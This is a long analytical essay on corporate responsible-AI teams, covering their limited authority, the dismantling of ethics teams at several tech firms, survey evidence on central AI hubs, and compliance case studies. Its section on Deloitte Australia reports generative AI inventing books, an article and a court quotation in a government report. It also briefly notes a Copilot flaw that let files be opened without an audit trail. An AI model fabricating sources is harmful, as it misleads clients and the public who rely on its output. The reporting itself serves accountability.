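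Ethics staff lacked formal authority, so they used tact. One rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the harm is also a defect that customers would notice, as with the voice assistant. It is less useful when a product does what the buyer wants but harms somebody else.

Staff who objected openly took a personal risk. One man started his company's AI ethics programme but later left because he expected that he would one day have to expose a problem and would have no protection if he did. Interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and had to stay diplomatic with hostile colleagues.

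The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could have skewed the sample in either direction, since unhappy staff may have been keener to talk and the most frightened may have stayed silent. A small check outside the ethics teams supports the participants' account. Of six product managers at large technology firms who answered the researchers, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

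A few interviewees described stronger systems, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any use that the assessment identified as sensitive. They usually liked these systems, but most of the other interviewees said their companies had nothing comparable.

### Teams that companies cut, split or moved

Senior executives also decide whether to keep a review team. Between 2022 and 2024, four large technology companies dissolved or broke up teams that worked on the ethics of their products.

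Twitter dismissed its whole ethical AI team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. The team had worked to make Twitter's algorithms fairer and more transparent, according to VentureBeat. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led it. Gizmodo found posts by about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs. *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reports that Musk defended the company's layoffs as a whole. Twitter had no active press team from that month, according to Fortune (2023). Because the layoffs affected thousands of employees, the case shows that the ethics team had no special protection, but not that Musk objected to its advice.

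Microsoft's cuts to its ethics and society team provide better evidence of a motive. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020 and helped product groups apply the company's principles. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the company reduced it to about seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023. In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. He said much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said the team was "evolving" and would put more of its energy into the product groups.

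The team had recently written a memo about Bing Image Creator, an image generator. Testers had found that an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", were enough to produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. If both accounts are true, the team had some influence on the product but could not insist on the measures it thought necessary.

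Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in that office and in product teams.

In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Fortune (2022), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, links this to cost-cutting as profits fell. Meta had a separate Responsible AI team, and in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, it said it was continuing to invest in that team (Meta, 2023). It split the team up later that month. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that most members moved to the group building generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reports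 that a Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said the company would keep investing in safe AI and the former members would still support such work across Meta.

Google announced in May 2021 that it would double its AI ethics research staff. A year later, a former member of its Ethical AI team told Tech Brew (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened". Marian Croak, who had announced the plan, replied that the teams were growing, but the statement Tech Brew published included no number. In 2023, Google denied a *Financial Times* report about its ethics staff and said it was still investing in these teams.

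Google also had a Responsible Innovation team, which checked whether products met the company's AI principles. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes the team as a mix of specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai, who founded the team in 2018, left it in January 2024 and that 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety department. Chen's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (2024) reports that the other 10% stayed and that another influential member, Sara Tangdall, left. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* notes that a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

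These cases show how little the teams could do about cuts, though they are not evidence of how common cuts were across the industry, because journalists report closures more often than growing teams. Only Twitter dismissed everybody. The other firms kept some of the staff or a sister team and said that the work would go on. A company can honestly say this while removing the group that could most easily compare products and object to one of them.

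In 2025 and 2026, the central offices at Microsoft and Salesforce were still reviewing hundreds of projects a year, and more companies were assigning AI governance to dedicated staff. This doesn't show what happened to the reviewers Meta and Google reassigned, or whether those reviewers can still delay a product.

### How to test a charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics teams or principles to improve a firm's image without changing what it does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies make polluting practices look environmentally friendly. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

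Ali and colleagues think the charge is too simple. The ethics staff they interviewed got some products changed through persuasion and personal contacts, even though their companies gave them little support. A company may also set up a weak team because nobody thought hard about its powers, without meaning to deceive anyone.

Outsiders can rarely establish intentions, but they can ask what a team can do. These five tests cover the main ways a company can make its reviewers independent or keep them weak.

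| Test | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rights | A written rule lets a named reviewer block a launch, and nobody in the product group can overrule it | The team "advises" or "guides" |
| Budget | The team has its own money for staff, testing and new data | A promise to expand |
| Reporting line | The head of the team reports to the board, the chief executive or a risk officer | The head reports to the executive whose products the team reviews |
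| Published refusals | The company reports how many projects reviewers refused, delayed or changed | The company reports only how many it reviewed |
| Protection for objectors | Staff can complain to somebody outside their management chain, and the company punishes retaliation | A general invitation to speak up |

Few companies publish enough information to answer this objection. AstraZeneca's board has an explicit veto over high-risk uses, but the accounts that Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce publish do not show that their central teams can block an ordinary product.

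A budget matters because finding a fault is often cheaper than fixing it. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed asked whether a team would have the money to replace a faulty dataset, or even the staff to test for bias. If the money has to come from the product group, the product manager can block the work without formally refusing it.

Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Some have good reasons, such as client confidentiality, but they could still publish totals. The number of refusals alone can mislead. An office that reviews 400 projects, refuses none and requires major changes to 150 probably has more influence than one that refuses four and changes nothing else. Companies therefore need to publish the number of projects refused and the number changed, with examples of the changes.

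A central team's power also depends on what happens to reviewers who object. In Platformer's account, Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she published a paper critical of large language models, and several of Ali's interviewees mentioned her case as a warning. Platformer adds that companies may also discourage written objections because, if a product later causes harm, a court could order the company to hand over a memo that predicted it. Requiring every objection to be recorded would help outsiders, but some managers might respond by keeping reviewers away from their projects.

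A team that fails all five tests may still improve products by persuasion, but it cannot rely on this. The company should not present such a team as a check on company decisions.

### Whether formal roles give reviewers more power

Defenders of central teams reply that the interview studies describe an early period, when ethics staff were often volunteers. Deng and colleagues support this point. Companies now have more specialists and written procedures, and more companies test systems before launch. A product manager can ignore a volunteer more easily than a required step in the release process.

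But Deng and colleagues warn that required steps can become "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees and documents that satisfy a regulator but goes on building the same products. They cite Edelman, who found it in American personnel departments after anti-discrimination law was passed. Courts accepted a company's procedures as evidence that it had tried to be fair, even where its treatment of employees had not changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy work.

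The studies in the review suggest that review boards for algorithms are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, money or a fixed place in product development. The evidence therefore supports the claim that governance roles have become more formal, but gives only limited support to the claim that the people in them can stop a product.

### Whether regulation and customers give reviewers leverage

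A reviewer without a veto can still win an argument by pointing to a fine or a lost sale. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose fixing a recruitment tool would delay its launch and cost the company €1 million in sales. The reviewer estimates a 2% chance that the fault will cause a scandal costing €20 million, an expected loss of €400,000. A manager who compares only these figures will launch. If the law adds a 5% chance of a €15 million fine, the expected loss rises by €750,000 to €1.15 million, and delay becomes cheaper.

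Practitioners say this argument works. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff often cited legal risk to get support for responsible-AI work, particularly at companies that already had strong legal departments. Even the prospect of a law led some companies to write policies and hire specialists. Work on explaining how a model reaches its results also gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it. Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take the work seriously, especially if it included fines, though some feared crude rules that would fit certain products badly.

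This reply has the best support of those offered, because staff in different countries and industries report the same thing and their accounts fit the companies' financial interests. The evidence is still mainly what practitioners say persuaded their managers, and few studies have measured whether the products became safer.

This leverage is also limited. The calculation of expected loss counts what the company might lose, but leaves out harm to rejected job applicants unless they sue or attract publicity. Employers who buy the tool may not speak up for applicants either, because they want to fill vacancies quickly. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, which probably weakens the reviewer's argument until then. The company would also bear any loss, while the manager's bonus may still depend on the launch date.

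### Whether reviewers gain influence inside product groups

When Microsoft and Meta broke up their teams, both said the staff would continue the work elsewhere in the company. There is a good argument for such moves, because a reviewer who sits with the engineers hears about a project in its first week, when its data and purpose are still easy to change. Ali's interviewees had their best experiences when they joined a project early. Rakova and colleagues list roles inside product groups among the arrangements that helped, and Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible-AI work lasts longer when it is part of ordinary development.

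The same studies give reasons for caution. Product managers control their groups' time and money, and under pressure they put the launch first. A reviewer who works for a product manager has to criticise the person who may decide her pay and promotion. She also sees only one group's products, so she may not notice when other groups make the same mistake. After most of Microsoft's ethics and society team had moved, those who remained said they were too few to carry out their plans.

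None of these studies compared similar products with reviewers inside and outside the product group, so the effect of reviewers' placement on harm is unknown. The interviews support using embedded staff to improve designs, but not closing the central team, because embedded reviewers need someone outside the group to take disputes to. Microsoft currently has both part-time advisers in its product groups and a central office for sensitive cases. Meta announced in 2023 where most of the staff would go, but the published statements did not name anyone outside the generative AI group who could refuse one of its launches.

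## Whether central teams make AI projects succeed more often

Jung and colleagues claim that about 85% of AI initiatives fail, though the figure has a weak basis. They give four reasons for failure: a system costs more than it brings in, its model performs too poorly to be useful, it meets no real need, or it causes serious ethical problems. They describe central AI teams as one response. If the figure is right, even a modest improvement from a central team would be worth a lot of money.

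### Where the 85% figure comes from

Jung and colleagues cite four sources for the figure. One is a 2018 post by Chrissy Kidd on the blog of BMC, a software company. Kidd wrote that three in 20 AI projects would succeed.

Kidd was interpreting a forecast by Gartner (2018), a technology research firm, that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams" managing them. Kidd changed erroneous outcomes into failure, and Jung and colleagues changed a forecast for 2018–22 into a statement about 2025. Erroneous outcomes are different from failure, because a system can make biased decisions and still earn money, or be accurate and fail because nobody uses it.

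Gartner's press release gives no data to support the forecast. Only 4% of the chief information officers in its survey had put AI into use by then, so there was little experience to base it on. The International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* objects that nobody had measured the failure rate in even a systematic sample of AI projects, but it also gives no data for its own claim that AI "won't fail 85% of the time".

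Gartner's own surveys reported better results. Later in 2018, Gartner (2018) surveyed 307 digital commerce organisations that were using or piloting AI, and about 70% called their projects very or extremely successful. Gartner (2022) found that, on average, 54% of AI projects moved from pilot to production. Neither survey counted erroneous outcomes, so neither can be used to test the forecast, but both are hard to reconcile with an 85% failure rate.

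The second source, *Beyond the Hype* (Ermakova, Blume and colleagues, 2021), reports a 2019 survey of 112 people with experience of data projects. The survey asked what share of their projects had added real business value. Of the respondents, 18% said less than a quarter, 23% said between a quarter and a half, and 21% said more than three-quarters. These answers suggest that many projects were disappointing, but they don't add up to an 85% failure rate. *Beyond the Hype* also mentions a 2014 survey in which respondents regarded 27% of data projects as successful, implying a 73% failure rate.

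The remaining two sources are a 2020 book by Joyce Weiner and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why So Many Data Science Projects Fail to Deliver*, an article about five common obstacles. The 85% figure may have more than one origin, since Data Science PM's *Why Big Data Science & Data Analytics Projects Fail* attributes another 85% figure, for big data projects, to Gartner in 2017.

### What newer surveys count as failure

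Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give very different failure rates because they define success differently. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), only 25% of AI initiatives since 2023 had delivered the return on investment that companies expected. By this test, a project that returned 8% when the company expected 15% would count as a failure, even though it made money.

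PwC asked chief executives about their whole company. Brady and Lichtenberg (2026), in *PwC's global chairman says most leaders have forgotten 'the basics'*, report that 56% of the 4,454 who responded were getting nothing out of AI, while 10% to 12% saw benefits in revenue or costs, which leaves about a third of the companies unexplained. The article also mentions an August 2025 MIT finding that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing, but doesn't define failing.

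McKinsey's latest survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. In it, 37% credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Results within departments looked somewhat better. Among respondents whose companies used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there over the past year.

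A company can therefore have successful projects and still see almost no change in its profit. Three projects that each save $1 million a year would raise an annual profit of $500 million by only 0.6%.

| Test of success | Share that passed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The project moved from pilot to production | 54% of projects | Gartner, 2022 |
| The project gave the return the company expected | 25% of projects | IBM Institute for Business Value |
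| The company got some benefit from AI | At most 44% of companies | Brady and Lichtenberg |
| AI added something to operating profit | 37% of respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| AI added at least 5% of operating profit and "significant" value | 6% of respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Ordinary IT projects also often fail when success is defined strictly. INFORMS's *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2024) cites a 2020 Standish Group report that found only 19% of IT projects met their goals for scope, time, budget and quality. Some failures are also cheap and useful, such as a four-week pilot that proves an idea won't work and may save a company a year of building it.

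Most AI projects probably return less than their sponsors hoped. This gives companies a reason to look for better ways to choose and run projects, but it doesn't show whether a central team would help.

### Surveys that consulting firms use to argue for central programmes

PwC, BCG and McKinsey compare companies that do well with AI to the rest, and recommend what the successful ones do. PwC's newest study of this kind is *Want ROI from AI?* (2026). Most of these comparisons include little or nothing about how companies organise their AI teams.

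| Research | Who answered | Measure of success | What it covered on team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC performance study | 1,217 senior executives, October–November 2025 | Revenue and savings that executives credit to AI, relative to their industry | Governance boards and project owners, but no reported comparison of firms with and without a hub |
| PwC survey of chief executives | 4,454 chief executives, published January 2026 | Benefits in revenue or costs | Nothing reported |
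| BCG figures on leading companies | Not stated | Revenue growth and shareholder return | Nothing reported |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 people, May–June 2026 | Share of operating profit that respondents credit to AI | One item, on a "transformation office" |

PwC's best-known result is that 20% of the companies in its performance study captured 74% of the returns from AI. In its predictions for 2026, PwC also says that success is limited to a few companies, and it recommends a programme led from the top. This concentration does not itself show that such programmes work, because returns can be concentrated for many reasons, including chance, as they are in a lottery.

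PwC also scored each company's "AI fitness" based on 60 management and investment practices. The highest-scoring companies had 7.2 times the AI-driven performance of the others. Part of this gap arises because the score includes how widely a company uses AI. A company that uses AI in every department will credit more of its revenue and savings to AI than one that uses it in two.

The answers about organisation give some support to both sides. PwC's leading companies were 1.5 times as likely as others to have a governance board drawn from several departments, and 2.4 times as likely to keep a central catalogue of reusable AI components. They were also more likely to appoint people inside business units to direct AI projects. PwC describes a board that sets policy, teams that apply it in their daily work, and a process in which only the riskiest cases go back to the board. This is a hub-and-spoke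 structure, and it is little evidence for or against having a central team choose the projects.

The January survey contains even less about structure. Mohamed Kande, PwC's global chairman, told Fortune that companies had neglected the basics, such as clean data, solid business processes and governance. A company could fix all of these with or without a hub.

At BCG, Martin and colleagues report that the companies most advanced in AI had 1.7 times the revenue growth of the slowest and 3.6 times the shareholder return over three years. They say the difference comes from focusing a company's resources, and they recommend a hub as a way to catch up. They don't say how many companies in either group have a hub. Revenue and share prices depend on much besides AI, and a company that is already growing fast has more money to spend on AI.

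A medical technology client of BCG launched new use cases twice as fast after creating a hub. This is more direct evidence on whether central teams help AI projects succeed, but launch speed does not show whether the tools were any good. The client also gave the hub a technical platform team and its own risk assessment, and the hub's staff might have been just as fast working in the business units.

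McKinsey's survey asked the most relevant question, which was whether the organisation had a "transformation office" or equivalent with the authority to speed up the spread of AI tools and remove bottlenecks. High performers, the 6% in the last row of the first table, were more likely than others to say yes. But there were only 92 of them, so percentages for this group have a margin of error of up to about 10 points either way.

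High performers also differed from the rest in many other ways. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others, and they were more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. A company that committed to AI would probably set up a transformation office whether or not the office improved its results.

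### IBM's comparison of central and decentralised structures

Early in 2025, IBM, the Dubai Future Foundation and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 624 chief AI officers in 22 countries. They asked for "the best description of the AI operating model in your organization today". Respondents with a centralised or hub-and-spoke model had a 36% higher ROI on AI than those with a decentralised one, and had moved twice as many pilots into production.

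The 36% is a relative difference, so if decentralised companies earned a 10% return, the others earned 13.6%. The IBM Institute for Business Value doesn't publish either return. It also puts centralised and hub-and-spoke companies in one group, although supporters and critics of central teams disagree mainly about how much the centre should decide. The result could come entirely from companies where business units make most decisions and a central team handles the hard ones.

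The survey's sample is also a problem. IBM selected respondents to cover a range of countries and industries, not at random, and all of them were chief AI officers or had equivalent roles, so the survey leaves out companies that do well without such an officer. The decentralised companies it does include are unusual because each appointed someone to lead its AI work but left most of the control elsewhere.

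Chief AI officers are also judging their own work when they report its return, and 68% of those in the same survey said they start AI projects even if they can't assess the impact.

The most serious problem is that companies change their structure as they grow more experienced. Among companies with an AI pilot in just one function, 40% had a decentralised model, compared with 10% of those that had spread AI across functions and business units. The share with a centralised or hub-and-spoke model was 44% in the first group and 70% in the second. A company with one pilot has had little chance to earn a return or put several projects into production, whatever its structure.

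A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Assume that structure has no effect at all, that experienced companies earn twice the return of beginners, and that the sample contains equal numbers of both. For every 40 beginners with a decentralised model, there are then 10 experienced companies. If a beginner earns 1 unit of return and an experienced company earns 2, the decentralised average is:

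(40 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 50 = 1.2

For centralised and hub-and-spoke companies, the average is:

(44 × 1 + 70 × 2) ÷ 114 = 1.61

The second group's return is about 35% higher, very close to the 36% IBM found. The assumptions are invented, and IBM's percentages for beginners add up to 104, so the shares are approximate. But the calculation shows that experience alone could produce a gap of this size. IBM lists several statistical methods it used but doesn't say whether the 36% figure adjusts for a company's experience, size or industry.

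In its press release, IBM (2025) goes beyond the survey's findings by saying that organisations with a centralised or hub-and-spoke model "can realize" the higher return. This wording suggests that a company could earn that return by reorganising.

IBM has also compared companies that have a chief AI officer with those that don't. In 2025, it reported that the first group's ROI was 10% higher. A year later, the gap was 5%, according to IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer*, and the role had become much more common. The gap may have shrunk because the first companies to create the role were already better at AI than the rest, because new officers need time to produce results, or because the two surveys reached different kinds of company. IBM itself has no chief AI officer. Joanne Wright, the executive closest to the role, coordinates the work, but each IBM leader is accountable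 for adopting AI in their own team.

Many companies also centralise only some of their AI work. McKinsey's 2025 survey, *How organizations are rewiring to capture value*, asked about different parts of the work separately. Companies often fully centralised risk, compliance and data governance, but most often only partly centralised technical staff and the adoption of AI tools. Two such companies that work in the same way might describe themselves differently to IBM, one as centralised and the other as hub-and-spoke.

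### Evidence for leaving projects with business units

The evidence that decentralised companies do better is no stronger. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who use AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Much of this use doesn't need a central team to select projects, since an employee can decide alone to draft a report with a chatbot. But only 37% of respondents saw any effect on their organisation's profit. Supporters of central teams can argue from this gap that scattered use achieves little for the company, while critics can reply that companies need time to turn individual gains into profit. The survey didn't ask who had chosen the tools, so it can't settle the argument.

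Research on why projects fail also gives some support to each side. Ermakova and colleagues asked respondents which stages of work had most affected unsuccessful projects. Understanding the business came first, with 38% calling its effect critical and another 25% calling it significant. People in the business unit are likely to be best at this. But 34% called poor data quality critical, and 30% said the same of problems with data access. A central team may be better placed to solve these problems when several departments hold the data. A gap between business strategy and the analytics work, which 54% blamed, could arise with either kind of team.

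These are opinions about past failures, mostly from before generative AI. They suggest that a good arrangement needs both knowledge of the work and access to company-wide data, but they don't compare the results of different arrangements.

### How a hub can look effective without having any effect

Any survey of companies that chose their own structure can have the same problem as IBM's comparison. This invented example uses data quality instead of experience.

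In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, half have good data and half have poor data. Of the 100 with good data, 80 have a central team, perhaps because they began investing in technology earlier. Of the 100 with poor data, only 20 have one. Among firms with good data, 60% succeed with AI, compared with 20% of those with poor data. Having a central team makes no difference to the success rate in either group.

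| | Firms with a hub | Successful | Firms without a hub | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good data | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Poor data | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All firms | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

A firm with poor data that set up a hub would still have a 20% chance of succeeding. But a survey covering only hubs and results would show that firms with hubs succeed 52% of the time and the others 28%, so a consultant could truthfully say that firms with a hub are nearly twice as likely to succeed.

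Firms with hubs could succeed more often even if hubs did harm. If a hub lowered a firm's chance of success by five percentage points, then among the 100 firms with hubs, 44 of the 80 with good data and 3 of the 20 with poor data would succeed. That makes 47%, still far above the 28% for firms without hubs.

PwC's performance study shows the same pattern. The leading companies were more likely to have a governance board, but they were also 1.7 times as likely to provide high-quality data for their priority projects, and they invested a share of their revenue in AI that was 2.5 times as large. Any of these differences could explain part of their success.

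Researchers can correct for data quality by comparing firms within each row of the table, where the apparent benefit disappears. But they can correct only for things they have measured, and few surveys measure how capable a chief executive is. A capable chief executive might both improve a company's AI projects and favour a hub.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a company whose first few projects succeed may create a hub to spread them. And if a company closes a hub that performed badly, it will appear in the next survey among the companies without one, making that group look worse.

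### A study that could answer the question

A large company could learn much more by introducing its hub to business units in stages, in random order. For example, a company with 24 units that do similar work could randomly divide them into four groups of six and add one group to the hub every six months. Each unit would continue to choose and run its own projects until its group joined.

The waiting units show what would have happened without the hub. Say that 30% of projects succeed in every unit at the start. A year later, better AI models have raised the rate to 38% in the units still waiting, while the rate in the units that have joined is 42%. A before-and-after comparison would put the hub's effect at 12 percentage points, but a comparison with the waiting units puts it at four.

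The company has to define success before it starts. It might count a project as successful if people still use the tool a year after launch and it has saved more than it cost, including a share of the hub's salaries. Finance staff who don't report to the hub should judge whether a project meets that definition.

The success rate alone would be misleading, since a hub can raise it by approving only safe projects. Suppose a unit used to run 20 projects a year. Eight succeeded and gained $200,000 each, while the other 12 lost $50,000 each, for a net gain of $1 million. The hub then approves only five projects a year, and four succeed. The success rate has doubled from 40% to 80%, but the net gain has fallen to $750,000. The study should therefore also measure each unit's net gain and record the proposals that the hub turned down.

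A hub usually brings extra specialists and money as well as central decisions. To separate these effects, the company could give some of the waiting units the same specialists and budget but let them choose their own projects. If these units did as well as the units in the hub, the benefit would have come from the resources and not from central selection.

The study would need about 350 projects with the hub and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%. In practice it would need more, because projects in the same unit share managers and data and so tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the 24 units starts ten projects a year, the company produces only 240, so several companies would probably have to combine their results.

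The study might also underestimate the hub's benefits, because waiting units could copy tools the hub has built. Savings from reuse may appear only after several units have joined, and once the last group joins, there are no waiting units left for comparison. Leaving a few units outside the hub for two or three years would allow a longer comparison, though their managers might object.

Companies already introduce central AI teams in stages. BCG's consumer goods client, for example, began with marketing. Companies that start with their most promising department can't tell how much of its success is due to the central team. Drawing lots to decide which department goes first would cost little more, but managers would have to accept that the keenest department might have to wait.

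## Whether central teams prevent harm and breaches of the law

A central AI team can offer three kinds of evidence that it prevents harm. The first is its activity, such as reviewing projects and training staff. The second is the resulting product changes, such as a new safeguard, a delayed launch or a refusal. The third is outcomes for the company and the people its systems affect, such as fewer injuries, fewer unfair rejections or fewer fines.

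Reviews may change nothing, and a change such as a new warning may prevent no harm if users never read it.

### What Microsoft, Google and IBM report

The table sorts figures from Microsoft's 2026 report, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and IBM's 2024 retrospective on its ethics board's first five years.

| Company | Activity | Product changes | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI in a year; 99% of staff trained | Examples, but no total | More than 600 AI safety or security cases in 2025, with no earlier figure for comparison |
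| Google | Over 350 exercises in 2025 in which specialists tried to make its AI produce harmful content | Examples, but no total | No count of incidents in its account of testing and monitoring |
| IBM | Yearly AI ethics training for all staff; more than 600 suppliers trained by the end of 2023 | A general description of safeguards | None |

The clearest product change is in Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that answers questions about people's symptoms and medical records. During its sensitive-use review, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that the service might rely on poor sources or answer without knowing enough. A user who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions and favour sources that meet a published standard of credibility. Microsoft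 does not report whether users got safer advice as a result, or whether the product team would have done the same without the office.

In another case, the developers of an image generator found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the user had not asked for children. They made the child-safety filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. This is good evidence that testing changes products, but the developers did the testing themselves, so it provides little evidence about the central office.

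Microsoft's nearest equivalent to outcome data comes from its security response centre, which received over 11,000 reports in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases for more than 600 of them. Microsoft classed 13% of cases as harm from AI, 21% as disclosure of information and 28% as not a vulnerability. Because these figures cover only one year, they cannot show whether reviews reduced harm.

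Google publishes outcomes for some projects meant to do good. For example, it reports a 90% drop in food insecurity after its flood forecasts triggered early cash payments to households in Nigeria. It gives no comparable figure for its launch reviews. Prevented harm is much harder to count, but Google could count the launches that reviewers refused or delayed, and its account of the reviews omits that number too.

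### Deloitte Australia's report for the government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte compared the framework with government policy, business rules and the software behind it, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The contract was worth about A$440,000.

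DEWR published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed problems and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors, which appears in letters and emails that DEWR later released under freedom-of-information law:

- The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. One of them appeared on five different pages.
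- It cited a 2012 journal article by Carolyn Adams that also did not seem to exist.
- It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used the article to support a point about software design. The journalist's list describes the article as an argument against excessive conditions on benefits.

The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

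Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about the use of AI. DEWR had agreed that the firm could use specific AI tools to analyse software code, after assessing the case for them. But Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that these two uses of AI had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never mentioned AI as the cause.

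DEWR demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and DEWR put a corrected version online in early October. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes that had been deleted. Deloitte maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

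In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Two checks had failed. Staff did not tell the client about the extra uses of AI, perhaps because formatting citations seemed too minor. Nobody looked up the sources before the report went out. Doing so would have exposed the invented books, even to a reviewer who did not know AI was involved. The chief risk officer's review came only after an outsider had found the errors.

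The letters do not mention a central AI team. Such a team might have approved the code-analysis tools without hearing about the citations, because no one would have registered them as an AI project. The case is strong evidence that a company-wide policy can fail when project staff don't apply it, but weaker evidence about central review, which nobody seems to have requested.

### Why known failures give no failure rate

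Even at a company with a large central office, checks before release can miss faults. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log, the record of who has opened what. A separate Microsoft system had recorded the activity, so the company was able to search over 90 million log entries for victims. It found no evidence that anyone had used the fault to harm a customer, and it corrected the logging.

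Cases like these cannot show how often central teams fail, because nobody knows how many similar projects went well or how many faults remain hidden. A specialist was able to find Deloitte's errors because the government published the report, but such readers rarely see consulting reports written for private companies.

Suppose two consulting firms each write 1,000 reports a year using AI. One works mainly for governments, and 20 of its reports contain invented sources. Outsiders find the problem in five of them. The other works for private clients and has 40 such reports, but outsiders find the problem in only one. Newspaper coverage would make the first firm look five times worse, though its error rate is half the second's.

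### How one start-up turned legal duties into engineering tasks

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed a start-up's attempt to carry out the EU AI Act's requirements in its daily work. The start-up makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers, and about ten people there work in development and related jobs. Its products are not high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones were. It already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its developers did not necessarily know what the law would require of each product.

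Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, so in effect he was its central team. He took 14 requirements from the Act that developers could act on, covering documentation, data, risk management, transparency, performance, and human oversight and monitoring. He and the chief technology officer then adapted them to the company.

In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner attended a 90-minute workshop. They split into three groups, and each group took two of the six topics, wrote down what the company already did and suggested how to meet each requirement. Everyone then placed the suggestions on an impact-effort matrix. The researchers then refined the suggestions and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. The resulting tasks went into the software that developers already used to organise their work.

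The researchers tracked three tasks over the next eight weeks:

| Legal duty | Engineering task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of what the system does | Install software that logs each step of the AI's work | 32 hours | Engineers can trace errors that customers report, but the logs identify the customer's organisation and not the individual user |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Check the chatbot's name, icon and opening message | 2 hours | The chatbot already met the requirement |
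| Document how the system works | Interview three developers and draw diagrams of the system | 8 hours | Part of the required documentation exists, but developers saw negligible value in it beyond compliance |

The logging software is the main improvement. Engineers had previously relied on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors, and the developers had wanted such a tool anyway. Even so, it was nearly dropped in favour of other work. When the installation ran into trouble on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due.

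Some participants also changed their view of the law. One wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that these requirements compete with product quality for time and money.

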